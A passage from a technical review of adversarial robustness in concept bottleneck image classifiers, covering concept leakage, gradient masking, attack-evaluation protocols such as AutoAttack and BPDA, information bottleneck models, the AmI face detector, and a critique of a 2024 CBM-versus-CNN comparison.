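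Non-robust features may not explain all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit such features. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by letting them overlap. If that is right, concept labels would help to the extent that they reduce the overlap, and labelling one late layer does not obviously reduce it in earlier layers.

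### Scores that carry more than their concept

The filtering argument also assumes that a concept score contains information only about its concept. Researchers have known since 2021 that it often contains other information too, and they call this concept leakage.

Joint training makes leakage easy because the class loss can reach the encoder. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) on knee X-rays, where the task is to grade arthritis from ten clinical concepts. They trained models with just one concept in the bottleneck and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. Depending on the concept, the predictor with the true value had a root mean square error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades. The joint CBM's error was only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts, so the single concept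 score carried nearly all of the model's information about the grade.

Sequential training does not prevent leakage, although the sequential models in the same experiment did about as well as the true concept value, which suggested that it did. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all the 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits and trained an encoder to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer was always no. They then froze the encoder and trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The head's accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

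A concept score depends on how far the image lies from the concept's decision boundary, and that distance carries information about what kind of image it is. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the digit images varied most, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. The encoder was trained without the class labels but still passed on a lot of information about them.

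Mahinpei and colleagues ran no attacks, but the effect they describe could help an attacker. Suppose that odd digits typically get a probability of 0.02 for "is a 4" and even digits get 0.05. If the head relies on that difference, a shift of 0.03 can change the predicted class. The probability of "is a 4" would still be low, so a person checking the concepts would see nothing wrong.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent variables and defined the class by whether at least two were positive. They then trained a joint CBM with concept labels for only two of the three. A predictor given the true values of those two concepts had an AUC of 0.875 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking). The CBM had an AUC of 0.999 because its scores for the two concepts also encoded the third variable.

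*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes a remedy from Havasi and colleagues (2022) that rounds each concept to yes or no before it reaches the head. Rounding blocks the shift from 0.02 to 0.05, but not every kind of leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the digits. Sinha and Zhang report that rounded concepts leak more than unrounded ones, the opposite of what Mahinpei and colleagues found. Rounding also gives PGD a gradient of zero, an extreme case of the problem with the sigmoid.

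Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each score to contain information about its concept but does not penalize other information. They point out that, in the worst case, one score could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the loss. They propose an extra penalty on I(Z;X|C), the information that a score Z carries about the photograph beyond its concept C. This quantity is much closer to what the filtering argument needs than ΔI is. But a score with no leakage can still be fragile. A unit could detect black wings perfectly on every natural photograph by adding up ten weak inputs, and an attacker could flip its output by changing each input slightly.

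Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is benign, and often necessary, because a model without leakage cannot be accurate if its concept list is incomplete. He distinguishes leakage between concepts, where a concept's score reveals more about another concept than its true label does, from task leakage, where the score reveals more about the class. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also discusses benign leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may encourage a model to rely on accidental correlations, but sets this aside as a problem of deep networks in general. This reliance matters to a builder worried about attacks, because leakage that is harmless to accuracy may still reduce robustness. In the linear example, the ten weak inputs raise accuracy by eight points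 but cut the safe radius by more than four fifths.

A model can have almost no leakage and still have no filter. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in several designs as how much more their concept scores revealed about the class than the true concepts did. A plain CBM scored 0.0523, a probabilistic version scored 0.1084, and an energy-based model scored only 0.0017. The energy-based model scored so low because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. These values come from one training run per design.

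### Scores that respond to the wrong part of the bird

A score for leg colour should depend on the legs. Margeloiu and colleagues checked this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg, even when the encoder was trained without the class loss. They caution that saliency methods may not suit concept models. But *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), using a different saliency method, also found that the models could predict a part without visual information from it, and that many concept predictions seemed to rely on the bird's eye.

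Masking experiments give more direct evidence. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out regions of bird photographs and measured how far each concept score moved. Hiding the part that a concept describes moved its score by 0.113 on average, only slightly more than the 0.107 from hiding an unrelated part. The model predicted the same tail colour for a bird even when its tail was covered, because it had inferred the colour from the head and body.

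The bird labels make this likely because they are the same for a whole species, so anything that identifies the species also predicts the colour of its tail. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), training on chest X-rays labelled by class in the same way produced nearly the same saliency map for every concept. Raman and colleagues also found that training on more varied combinations of concepts made each score depend less on the others, so better data may fix part of the problem.

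Better data would probably not fix all of it. Raman and colleagues made simple images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions, choosing each shape independently of the others. The models learned every concept perfectly. The researchers then used PGD to change only the pixels outside a concept's own region, and they could move the average concept score by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 in every model, and by more than 0.9 in models with seven layers. The main version of this attack doesn't limit the size of the change, so it doesn't show that small perturbations would have the same effect, although they report similar results with limits that are not too tight.

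Blacking out an irrelevant shape moved the seven-layer model's scores by only 0.052 on average, compared with 0.5 for the relevant shape. By this simpler test, the model relied on the right part of the image, yet an attacker who changed only irrelevant parts could move its scores across their full range. Depth affected this vulnerability more than the number of weights or the size of each unit's receptive field did. Even after adversarial training, the attack still moved scores by 0.6 to 0.9.

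If a CBM properly separates its concepts, an attacker might have to change several regions of the image, such as the wings, the beak and the tail. This gives no protection under an L-infinity budget, because the attacker can change every pixel by the full amount at once. It could help under an L2 budget, because the attacker has to divide a fixed total among the regions. The L2 advantage may disappear when many concepts rely on the same patch around the eye.

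## Attacking both models hard enough to trust the gap

Measured robust accuracy is too high whenever the attack misses a harmful perturbation. Let A be a network's accuracy against the best possible attack, and let e be the extra accuracy it appears to have because the actual attack fell short. The measured gap between a CBM and its unlabelled twin is then

$$(A_{\text{CBM}} + e_{\text{CBM}}) - (A_{\text{twin}} + e_{\text{twin}}) = (A_{\text{CBM}} - A_{\text{twin}}) + (e_{\text{CBM}} - e_{\text{twin}}).$$

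The same attack can work well on one network and badly on the other, so using it on both can overstate their accuracy under attack by different amounts. If it overstates the CBM's accuracy by 12 points and the black-box network's by 2, the CBM gains a 10-point advantage that a better attack would remove.

The usual cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker even though harmful perturbations still exist close to the input. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Masking can also be an unintended result of a model's design, and it can happen at several points in a concept bottleneck model.

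### Saturated sigmoids

If a CBM has a sigmoid at the bottleneck, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), PGD multiplies the gradient through each concept by the sigmoid's slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

| Concept logit | True slope | Slope in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 12 | 0.000006 | 0.000006 |
| 18 | 0.000000015 | 0 |

Networks commonly compute with 32-bit numbers, and the largest such number below 1 is about 1 − 0.00000006. The sigmoid of 18 is closer to 1 than that, so it rounds to 1. The sigmoid's slope is its output times 1 minus its output, so the computed slope is exactly zero.

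PGD under an L-infinity budget uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so it would take exactly the same steps if every gradient shrank by the same factor. But the sign of zero is zero, so the attack doesn't change a pixel whose gradient is zero. Both points also hold for an L2 attack that scales the gradient to a fixed length.

The rounding affects only concepts that the network predicts are present with very high confidence. The sigmoid of −18 is 0.000000015, which can be stored in 32 bits because 32-bit numbers are spaced much more finely near zero, so the slope isn't rounded to zero. Suppose a crow photograph has a logit of 18 for "black wings" and −18 for "red wings". PGD still has a gradient for raising the "red wings" score, but none for lowering the "black wings" score.

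In practice, the slopes also shrink by very different factors. If "black wings" has a logit of 12 and "hooked beak" has a logit of 2, the gradient through the beak concept is multiplied by a slope about 17,000 times larger. Almost every pixel then moves in whichever direction changes the beak score, even if the head relies mostly on the wings.

The same thing can happen at the output of any classifier, including the twin. Cross-entropy, the usual class loss, has a gradient of zero once the probability of the correct class rounds to 1. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a published CIFAR-10 network. Nearly all its pixel gradients were exactly zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the class scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD much more effective. Concept training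 can change the size of a network's class scores, so a CBM and its twin may have this problem to different degrees even if neither has a sigmoid.

### Thresholded concepts

Rounding a concept to yes or no makes its value constant on both sides of the threshold, so PGD gets a zero gradient wherever it starts. But a perturbation that moves the logit from 0.1 to −0.1 still flips the concept from yes to no.

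Athalye and colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to get around such steps. The attacker runs the network forwards unchanged, but replaces the hard step with a similar smooth function when computing gradients. A stretched sigmoid such as σ(z/10) is a reasonable substitute for a concept's threshold. Its slope is about 0.025 at a logit of 2, 0.018 at 12 and 0.012 at 18. The same substitute also helps with an ordinary sigmoid, where it reduces the factor by which the beak concept outweighs the wing concept from 17,000 to 1.4.

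The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function for both the forward and backward passes, their attacks were many times less effective or failed completely. Even with an exact forward pass, the gradients are approximate, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

They tested BPDA on thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each colour value into a row of 0s and 1s. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Under the designers' own attack, a CIFAR-10 network with this encoding and no adversarial training kept 50% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full budget. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had seemed to give 80% robust accuracy, but the true figure was at most 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone. A CBM thresholds concepts near the end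 of the network instead of pixels, but this blocks the gradient in the same way.

### An order of attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a long checklist for testing defences and warns researchers not to follow it mindlessly. The steps below adapt the parts that matter most for a CBM and its twin. Both networks should go through all of them.

The attack should cover the whole pipeline, from any image resizing through the encoder and bottleneck activation to the head. If part of the network is random, as in some probabilistic CBMs, the attacker averages the gradient over several random draws at each step (Croce and Hein use 20). A simple check is to keep raising the perturbation budget. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle, so a classifier of 200 equally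 common species can be at most 0.5% accurate under the strongest attack. If measured accuracy levels off well above that, the attack has failed. For CBMs, another warning sign is that an attack on the concepts changes the predicted species more often than an attack on the species prediction itself. The gradient is then probably being lost between the head and the encoder.

The next step is to bypass flat or hard functions that block the gradient. The attacker can pass the gradient straight through a sigmoid to the concept logits, as if the sigmoid were not there. For a threshold, the attacker can use BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function on the backward pass. The model has not changed, so if its accuracy is substantially lower than under the earlier attack, gradient masking was weakening that attack.

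The attacker then replaces plain PGD with Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein designed to remove the need to choose a step size. APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget to search widely, and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size to search more finely and goes back to the best image found so far.

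APGD can also use a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{s_y - \max_{i \neq y} s_i}{s_{\pi_1} - s_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here s_i is the score of class i, y is the correct class, and π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so large scores can't mask the gradient as they do with cross-entropy. But this loss can't fix the zero gradient of a hard threshold inside the network, so attacking a CBM with thresholded concepts still requires BPDA.

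AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts the network as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy and one with a DLR loss that targets each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's output scores. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten points lower for 13.

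Large disagreements between the four attacks suggest masking. On the CIFAR-10 network with the vanishing gradients, APGD with cross-entropy left 79.7% accuracy, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.3%, whereas APGD with the DLR loss left 41.2%. Each attack also fails in some cases where others succeed, so one component of AutoAttack can't replace the full set. Across the 49 models, the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, but the cross-entropy attack was once 89 points behind. Targeting nine classes covers every wrong answer for a digit classifier but only a small fraction of the 199 wrong species for a bird classifier, so a careful study might try more targets.

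The next check is to run the attack with more steps and restarts. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to confirm that the attack does not become more successful, and trying at least ten random starting points. At a budget of 8/255, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. If accuracy keeps falling with each extra restart, the accuracy at the last restart is a poor measure of the network's robustness. A steep fall also suggests that the gradient leads the attack in the wrong direction from most starting points.

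An attack that uses no gradients provides a separate check. AutoAttack includes one, Square Attack, but limits it to 5,000 queries per image, and Carlini and colleagues note that such attacks sometimes need more than 100,000. They also recommend an attack that uses only the predicted class, such as the Boundary Attack, which moves along the boundary between two classes. It is slow, but saturated scores don't affect it. Since an attacker with gradients has more information, a query-only attack should almost never do better. When it does, gradient masking is the likely reason. On one CIFAR-10 model, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 32.3%.

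A small lead for the query-only attack should be judged more leniently on handwritten digits. Square Attack beat both versions of APGD by 0.6 to 5.6 points on eight of the nine digit models that Croce and Hein tested, including a standard adversarially trained network. On Concept MNIST, such a lead may therefore be due more to the digits than to the bottleneck, especially if the twin shows the same lead.

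Finally, the attacker transfers perturbations from one network to the other. Carlini and colleagues advise using a source network as similar as possible to the target, and a CBM's twin has the same layers. The attacker perturbs a photograph until the twin confidently gives a wrong species, then shows the result to the CBM. This attack needs no gradient from the CBM, so a saturated sigmoid or a threshold offers no protection. Transferred perturbations should succeed less often than direct ones. But against a network defended with thermometer encoding and adversarial training, images made to fool a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the designers' direct attack left it at 80%. The attacker should also transfer perturbations from the CBM to the twin, since the twin may be the one with masked gradients.

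An image counts as correct for a network only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Comparing a CBM's result under one attack with its twin's result under another would confuse differences between the attacks with differences between the networks. Even with this precaution, Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass every item on their list.

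### Information bottlenecks

The idea that a bottleneck filters out perturbations is older than the 2020 revival of CBMs. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, trained networks to pass on as little information about the image as possible while still predicting its class. If X is the image, Y the class and Z the features at the bottleneck, the training maximizes

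$$I(Z; Y) - \beta\, I(Z; X),$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets how strongly to compress. Neither term is easy to compute for images, so they use bounds on them. The encoder outputs an average and a spread for each of 256 features, the network draws a random value for each, and a linear layer turns the values into a digit. A penalty pulls each distribution towards the same standard bell curve, which blurs the details of the image.

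A concept bottleneck limits the number of units but not the information each can carry, which is why concept scores leak. An information bottleneck limits the information directly. Its units have no assigned meaning, and it can have more of them than a CBM (256 here, against 112 for the birds). The best digit networks of Alemi and colleagues let through somewhere between 10 and 100 bits per image. Their method uses only class labels, so it can't show the effect of concept labels, but it tests more directly than any CBM whether compression by itself removes adversarial perturbations.

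Alemi and colleagues reported that their networks were significantly more robust than ordinary ones. They reasoned that a small perturbation is less likely to get through a layer that maps each image to a blurred region instead of a point. A later variant, the conditional entropy bottleneck, appeared to beat adversarial training under PGD attack without reducing ordinary accuracy.

In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), including Alexander Alemi, who had led the original work, tested both kinds again. They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setting and compared them with plain networks of the same overall structure.

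On the digits, they also saw large gains at first under the fast gradient sign attack, which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign. But at a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn all ten digits into the same grey square, so no network should score above about 10%, and some still did. They then switched to PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 0.2, and robust accuracy fell to zero as they added random restarts. At a budget of 0.1, with enough restarts, the information bottleneck networks were less robust than the plain ones.

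The CIFAR-10 results are more mixed. Under a common 20-step version of PGD, some plain networks, trained on class labels alone and with no defence, beat an adversarially trained network with a reported robust accuracy of 45.8%. Under a much stronger combination of APGD and a multi-target attack, with 5 to 10 restarts and up to 200 steps, the accuracy of every plain network fell to zero. The first attack had overstated the robustness of some of them by more than 45 points. The same error with an unlabelled twin used as a control could make a CBM look worse than it is.

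The best conditional entropy network kept 15.8% under the strong attack, and some others also did significantly better than the plain networks. But results varied widely between seeds. Korshunova and colleagues could not identify why, though part of the variation may come from unreliable gradients that still weakened the attacks. They call the evidence for any gain over an undefended network inconclusive. The later *IB-RAR* (2023) reports gains from an information bottleneck both with and without adversarial training, but this claim needs the same checks.

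They also built a small example in which compression ought to help. The class depends on the sign of one input that ranges from −10 to 10, and a second input between −1 and 1 agrees with the class 90% of the time. An ideal information bottleneck would pass on only one bit, the sign of the first input. The trained network used both inputs, so an attacker could fool it by shifting the second by 1. So rewarding compression doesn't guarantee that training will find the compressed solution, even with only two inputs.

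### A detector built on facial features

Another early idea was to use human-readable features to detect adversarial images rather than resist them. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to VGG-Face, a network that recognises people from photographs. They assumed that the network identifies an unaltered face from features such as the eyes and nose, but that a perturbation works through neurons with no meaning to people. If so, a network that relied more on the readable neurons should disagree with the original network when the image is adversarial.

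To find the neurons for noses, Tao and colleagues pasted other people's noses onto a face and noted which neurons changed a lot. Then they pasted that face's nose onto other people and noted which neurons hardly changed. Neurons that passed both tests, by majority vote over ten images, counted as nose neurons. They did the same for the other features and made a copy of the network with these neurons strengthened and the rest weakened. Their detector, AmI, flags an image if the original network and the copy name different people. They reported that it caught 94% of adversarial images from seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary ones.

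AmI finds its features in an already trained network and still lets the other neurons contribute, so it is not a CBM. But it rests on a similar hope, that perturbations cannot easily act through features people understand.

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) shows that AmI is not robust. The attack picks a wrong identity at random and perturbs the face, ignoring the detector, until the original network is highly confident in that identity. It then checks whether the second network, which relies on features such as eyes and noses, makes the same mistake, and if not, it tries again. The attack eventually succeeded on every image, after a median of 25 attempts, and the detector caught none of the final images. The L-infinity budget was only 0.01, about a third of the usual one.

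Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) later defended the detector in part in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. They found that its performance depends heavily on a setting that controls how much it strengthens the readable neurons. At the default of 60, it caught only 19% of the images in one patch attack, but at 8 it caught the 97% reported in the original paper. They also used Carlini's code to make 6,705 adversarial images that all evaded the detector at the default setting, but it caught all of them when the setting was 5.

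This does not show that the detector is secure. The images were aimed at the original network and selected because they got past the old setting, so Carlini's procedure of trying until both networks agree might work as well against the new one. Ma and colleagues did not test this. They also give no false-positive rate for the setting of 5, and a detector that flagged every photograph would catch all 6,705 images too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had recommended reporting the false-positive rate along with the detection rate, and showing that an attacker who knows about the detector cannot evade it. Matching the published results for the other attacks required a different setting for each, from 8 to 19, and someone running the detector would not know which attack to expect.

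## Same layers, different objective: the pixel-attack results

In 2024, Rasheed and colleagues published what appears to be the first direct comparison of CBMs with an unlabelled twin under pixel attacks. They trained a sequential CBM, a joint CBM and what they call a standard CNN (convolutional neural network) on both the digits and the birds. The CNN is the twin, because it has the same encoder and head as the CBMs, including the narrow layer. The study therefore tests the effect of the training objective, not the narrow layer.

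### The three networks

The bird networks have the same layers as those of Koh and colleagues, followed by a softmax, which turns the class scores into probabilities. The joint model also uses the same concept weight, λ = 0.01. The joint loss sums 112 concept errors, so together they count 1.12 times as much as a class error equal to their average. The joint CBM's training objective therefore differs substantially from that of a black-box network with the same layers.

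The digit encoder is much smaller. It has two convolutional layers of 32 filters each, then a layer of 128 units, then the concept layer. The concept layer apparently has ten units for the digit itself and two for each further concept, so it has 14 units when the curved-line and straight-line concepts are included. The head has a hidden layer of 32 units and ten outputs, and λ is 1.

Ten of the 14 units have the digit as their label, so the sequential encoder is in effect trained on the class labels. The digit experiments can show whether the layer where those labels enter the network matters, but the bird experiments provide more evidence about human concepts.

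### Undefended networks under PGD

Rasheed and colleagues first used PGD with an L-infinity budget to attack networks trained without adversarial training. A budget of 0.1 lets an attacker shift every pixel by up to about 25 of 255 brightness levels. On unperturbed digits, the three networks were about equally accurate, with the sequential CBM slightly ahead. At budgets above 0.1, its lead grew to 2.15 points over the joint CBM and 3.67 over the twin.

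The bird networks failed at far smaller perturbation budgets, and the ranking reversed as the budget grew. The conversion below assumes that colour values run from 0 to 1, which the paper does not state.

| Budget | In steps of 1/255 | Most accurate on the birds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Twin |
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | Twin |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | Twin |
| 0.005 | 1.28 | Sequential CBM, by 9.03 points over the joint CBM and 10.7 over the twin |

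The two smallest attacks in the table are hard to carry out in practice. If an attacker saves the perturbed photograph as an ordinary 8-bit file, any change of less than half a step rounds back to the original value. The twin's lead at 0.0005 and 0.001 therefore matters only against someone who can feed unrounded values into the network. At 0.005, the attacker can change every colour value in the file by one step, but the attack is still weak, at about a third of the 4/255 that Bai and colleagues used on ImageNet.

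By subtraction, the joint CBM beat the twin by only about 1.7 points on the birds at 0.005. Both CBMs learned from the same concept labels, so the labels alone do not account for most of the sequential model's lead. The obvious remaining difference is that the class loss never reaches the sequential encoder. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that joint training may pass non-robust features on to the head, which fits the leakage that Margeloiu and colleagues found in joint encoders.

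Rasheed and colleagues could have tested this by varying λ, but they used only one value per dataset. If the class loss causes the joint encoder's fragility, its robust accuracy should rise towards the sequential model's as λ grows.

At 0.005, the sequential CBM was more accurate than the twin, despite its lower clean accuracy. It therefore lost fewer correct answers, both in number and as a share of those it started with, so robust accuracy and relative loss both favor it. If the twin's lead in clean accuracy was as large as in the experiments of Koh and colleagues, the twin lost over 17 points more than the sequential CBM.

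### The reversal after adversarial training

Rasheed and colleagues then adversarially trained all three networks with PGD and attacked them again. On the bird dataset, the black-box twin was now about nine points ahead of the CBMs. It was also significantly more robust at perturbation budgets other than the one used in training.

They also ran two attacks that the networks had not seen in training. The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for a perturbation δ that minimizes

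$$\|\delta\|_2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta),$$

where ℓ is a function that falls as the network gets closer to a wrong answer. The constant c sets how much a wrong answer is worth relative to a small perturbation, and the attacker finds a good value by binary search. DeepFool steps to its estimate of the nearest decision boundary and repeats until the class changes. Both measure perturbations by their L2 length, whereas the networks had trained against L-infinity perturbations.

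| Attack on the adversarially trained networks | Digits | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Twin slightly ahead | Twin ahead by about 9 points |
| C&W | Joint CBM ahead, except at a budget of 0.1, where the twin is slightly ahead | Twin ahead |
| DeepFool | Twin ahead at first, sequential CBM ahead above 0.1 | Twin ahead |

The digit results are also messier than the bird results in how they change with the training budget. When the networks were trained with a budget of 0.05 or 0.1, the joint CBM was the most robust to attacks with larger budgets than it had trained on. With larger training budgets, it and the twin performed almost identically.

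The C&W and DeepFool results are hard to interpret. Both attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, so they have no fixed budget, and given enough time they should fool almost any network on almost any image. Researchers therefore usually report how large the perturbation had to be. The budgets in the table presumably refer to the adversarial training. If the results are accuracies, they depend on when the search was stopped or on how large a perturbation could be and still count as a success, and the paper gives neither rule.

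Rasheed and colleagues write in their abstract that CBMs defend better against "a range of adversarial attacks". Their results on the bird images do not support this. The CBMs' lead there comes from one attack on undefended networks, and the black-box twin did better under all three attacks after adversarial training.

### Why the twin might gain more

Rasheed and colleagues argue that the reversal occurs because CNNs extract local features and can adapt to the pixel changes they encounter in training, while CBMs work at a higher level of abstraction and must use a fixed set of concepts. Local feature extraction cannot explain the difference, because the CBMs have the same convolutional layers as their black-box twin.

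The fixed set of concepts is a better explanation. Adversarial training lets the black-box twin use whichever features predict the species robustly. A CBM must still predict 112 given concepts, and the photograph may contain no robust evidence for some of them, such as the colour of a hidden wing.

Another possibility is that adversarial training gives the twin the same advantage as the sequential CBM. If the sequential encoder is more robust because it ignores some fragile features, adversarial training discourages the twin from using them too, and the twin's higher clean accuracy could then put it ahead again. The nine-point lead is not much larger than the seven-point difference in clean accuracy that Koh and colleagues found.

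It is also unclear how Rasheed and colleagues adversarially trained the sequential CBM. Their formulas describe perturbing each image to raise the class loss, and they list concept-specific perturbations as future work. But a sequential CBM's encoder must not be trained on the class loss. If only the head learned from perturbed images, the encoder remained as fragile as before, and a single linear layer on top could do little about it. If the class loss did update the encoder, the model was no longer a sequential CBM. They could have avoided the problem by perturbing images to raise the concept loss while training the encoder, but the formulas don't describe this.

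The joint CBM does not have this problem, because both losses update its encoder. Comparing it with the twin therefore gives better evidence that concept labels interfere with adversarial training on the birds. This study gives no reason to expect concepts to help when a model is adversarially trained, at least with photographs.

### How much to trust the undefended lead

A 10.7-point lead is too large to be explained by the choice of test photographs. If Rasheed and colleagues used all 5,794 photographs in the standard CUB test set, the sampling error is below one point per model. But they mention no repeated training runs, so the variation between random seeds is unknown. Clean accuracy varied little between seeds in Koh and colleagues' bird networks, though robustness can vary much more, as it did in Korshunova and colleagues' information bottlenecks.

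Gradient masking is a more serious worry. The twin's accuracy cannot be below zero, so the sequential CBM must still have classified at least 10.7% of the photographs correctly at a budget of 0.005. That is high for an undefended network. The undefended ResNet-50 that Bai and colleagues tested kept only 17.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at a fifth of this budget. The comparison is rough because the networks and photographs differ. Still, either the sequential encoder is unusually robust for a network never trained on perturbed images, or PGD missed perturbations that a better attack would find.

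The paper does not report the number of PGD steps, the step size, the number of restarts or any test for gradient masking. It also does not say whether the concept scores pass through a sigmoid before reaching the head. If they do, masking probably affects the sequential CBM more than the twin, because the concept loss pushes the CBM's scores towards the flat ends of the sigmoid and nothing pushes the twin's unnamed features there. Even without a sigmoid, large class scores could mask the gradient at the softmax.

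Rasheed and colleagues write that both layers of the digit head use ReLU, including the output layer. If this is literally true, every negative class score becomes zero and its gradient is blocked. PGD could then use gradients to lower the correct digit's score, but not to raise a wrong digit's score that is still negative. If the correct digit's score also dropped to zero while the rest were negative, all ten scores would be tied and the attack would have no gradient to follow. All three networks share this output layer, but how often it blocks the attack depends on their training. That difference could easily produce a lead of 3.67 points.

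Masking could also contribute to the reversal. Adversarial training uses images produced by PGD, so if PGD works badly on the sequential CBM, that model gets weaker training images than the twin and learns less from them. C&W or DeepFool would have been a useful check on the undefended bird networks, since the standard versions of both use the class scores directly and so avoid a saturated softmax, but the paper reports them only for the adversarially trained networks.

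Rasheed and colleagues attribute the concept model's lead, if it is real, to "conceptual integrity" and compression, which they say leaves an attacker with less to exploit. The black-box twin also passes every photograph through 112 units, so the layer's width cannot explain the lead. Concept training might make those units carry less information about the photograph, as their filtering argument requires, but they did not measure this.

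Alternatively, the sequential CBM may be harder to fool because it has learned less. Like the crow-and-gull classifier without its ten weak inputs, the sequential encoder may miss some fragile patterns that help tell species apart. The gain in robustness would still be real, but a builder might get it without paying for concept labels. Researchers could test this by training a twin with a stronger penalty on large weights, or stopping its training early, so that its clean accuracy matches the sequential CBM's. If the weakened twin is equally robust, the concepts are not needed for that robustness.

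The two-stage training schedule could also affect robustness. A sequential CBM first learns one task, then freezes its encoder and fits a new head, while the twin learns everything at once. Since the 112 concept labels are the same for a whole species, together they form a code for that species. Researchers could train a sequential network on random species codes with the same number of yes answers. If that network were as robust as the CBM, the human meaning of the concepts would not be the cause of the CBM's robustness.

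### Adding concepts to the digits

In a final experiment on the digits, Rasheed and colleagues started with the digit itself as the only concept and gradually added others, such as closed loops, points where lines cross, horizontal or vertical lines, and whether a digit is heavier at the top or the bottom. They count 0 among the digits with crossing lines, although most people don't write it that way. Clean accuracy hardly changed as they added concepts.

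On perturbed images, the twin was the least accurate throughout. With up to three added concepts, the joint CBM was about as easy to fool as the twin. With four, the joint CBM's accuracy rose sharply, past the sequential CBM's, then fluctuated as more were added. The sequential CBM's accuracy also varied.

Rasheed and colleagues conclude that robust concepts help and non-robust ones may not. That is plausible, but they did not measure how robust any single concept is. They also added the concepts cumulatively, so the jump at four concepts could come from the fourth concept, the number of concepts or a particular combination. The paper shows no sign of repeated runs, so some of the peaks and troughs may be differences between seeds.

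The added concepts also contain no new information, because each is a fixed property of the digit, which is already in the bottleneck. For example, any image labeled 8 gets the same label for closed loops. The extra labels can still change which features the encoder learns, but adding them is a poor model of adding to a list of bird concepts, where a new concept might separate two species that the existing ones could not.

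The networks may not have had the same shape here either. Each new concept adds two units to the concept layer, but Rasheed and colleagues remark that the number of concepts does not affect the CNN, which suggests that they used one CNN of fixed width throughout. If so, the CBMs with many concepts had a wider layer than the CNN did, and part of their lead could come from the extra width.

### Replications and nearby work

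A limited search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that repeat this comparison with pixel attacks. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) wrote in *Birds look like cars* that nobody had comprehensively verified the common belief that interpretable networks are more robust. Their work does not settle the question for CBMs, because they mainly attack networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with stored examples, and their attacks tamper with those examples or the training instead of perturbing pixels at test time.

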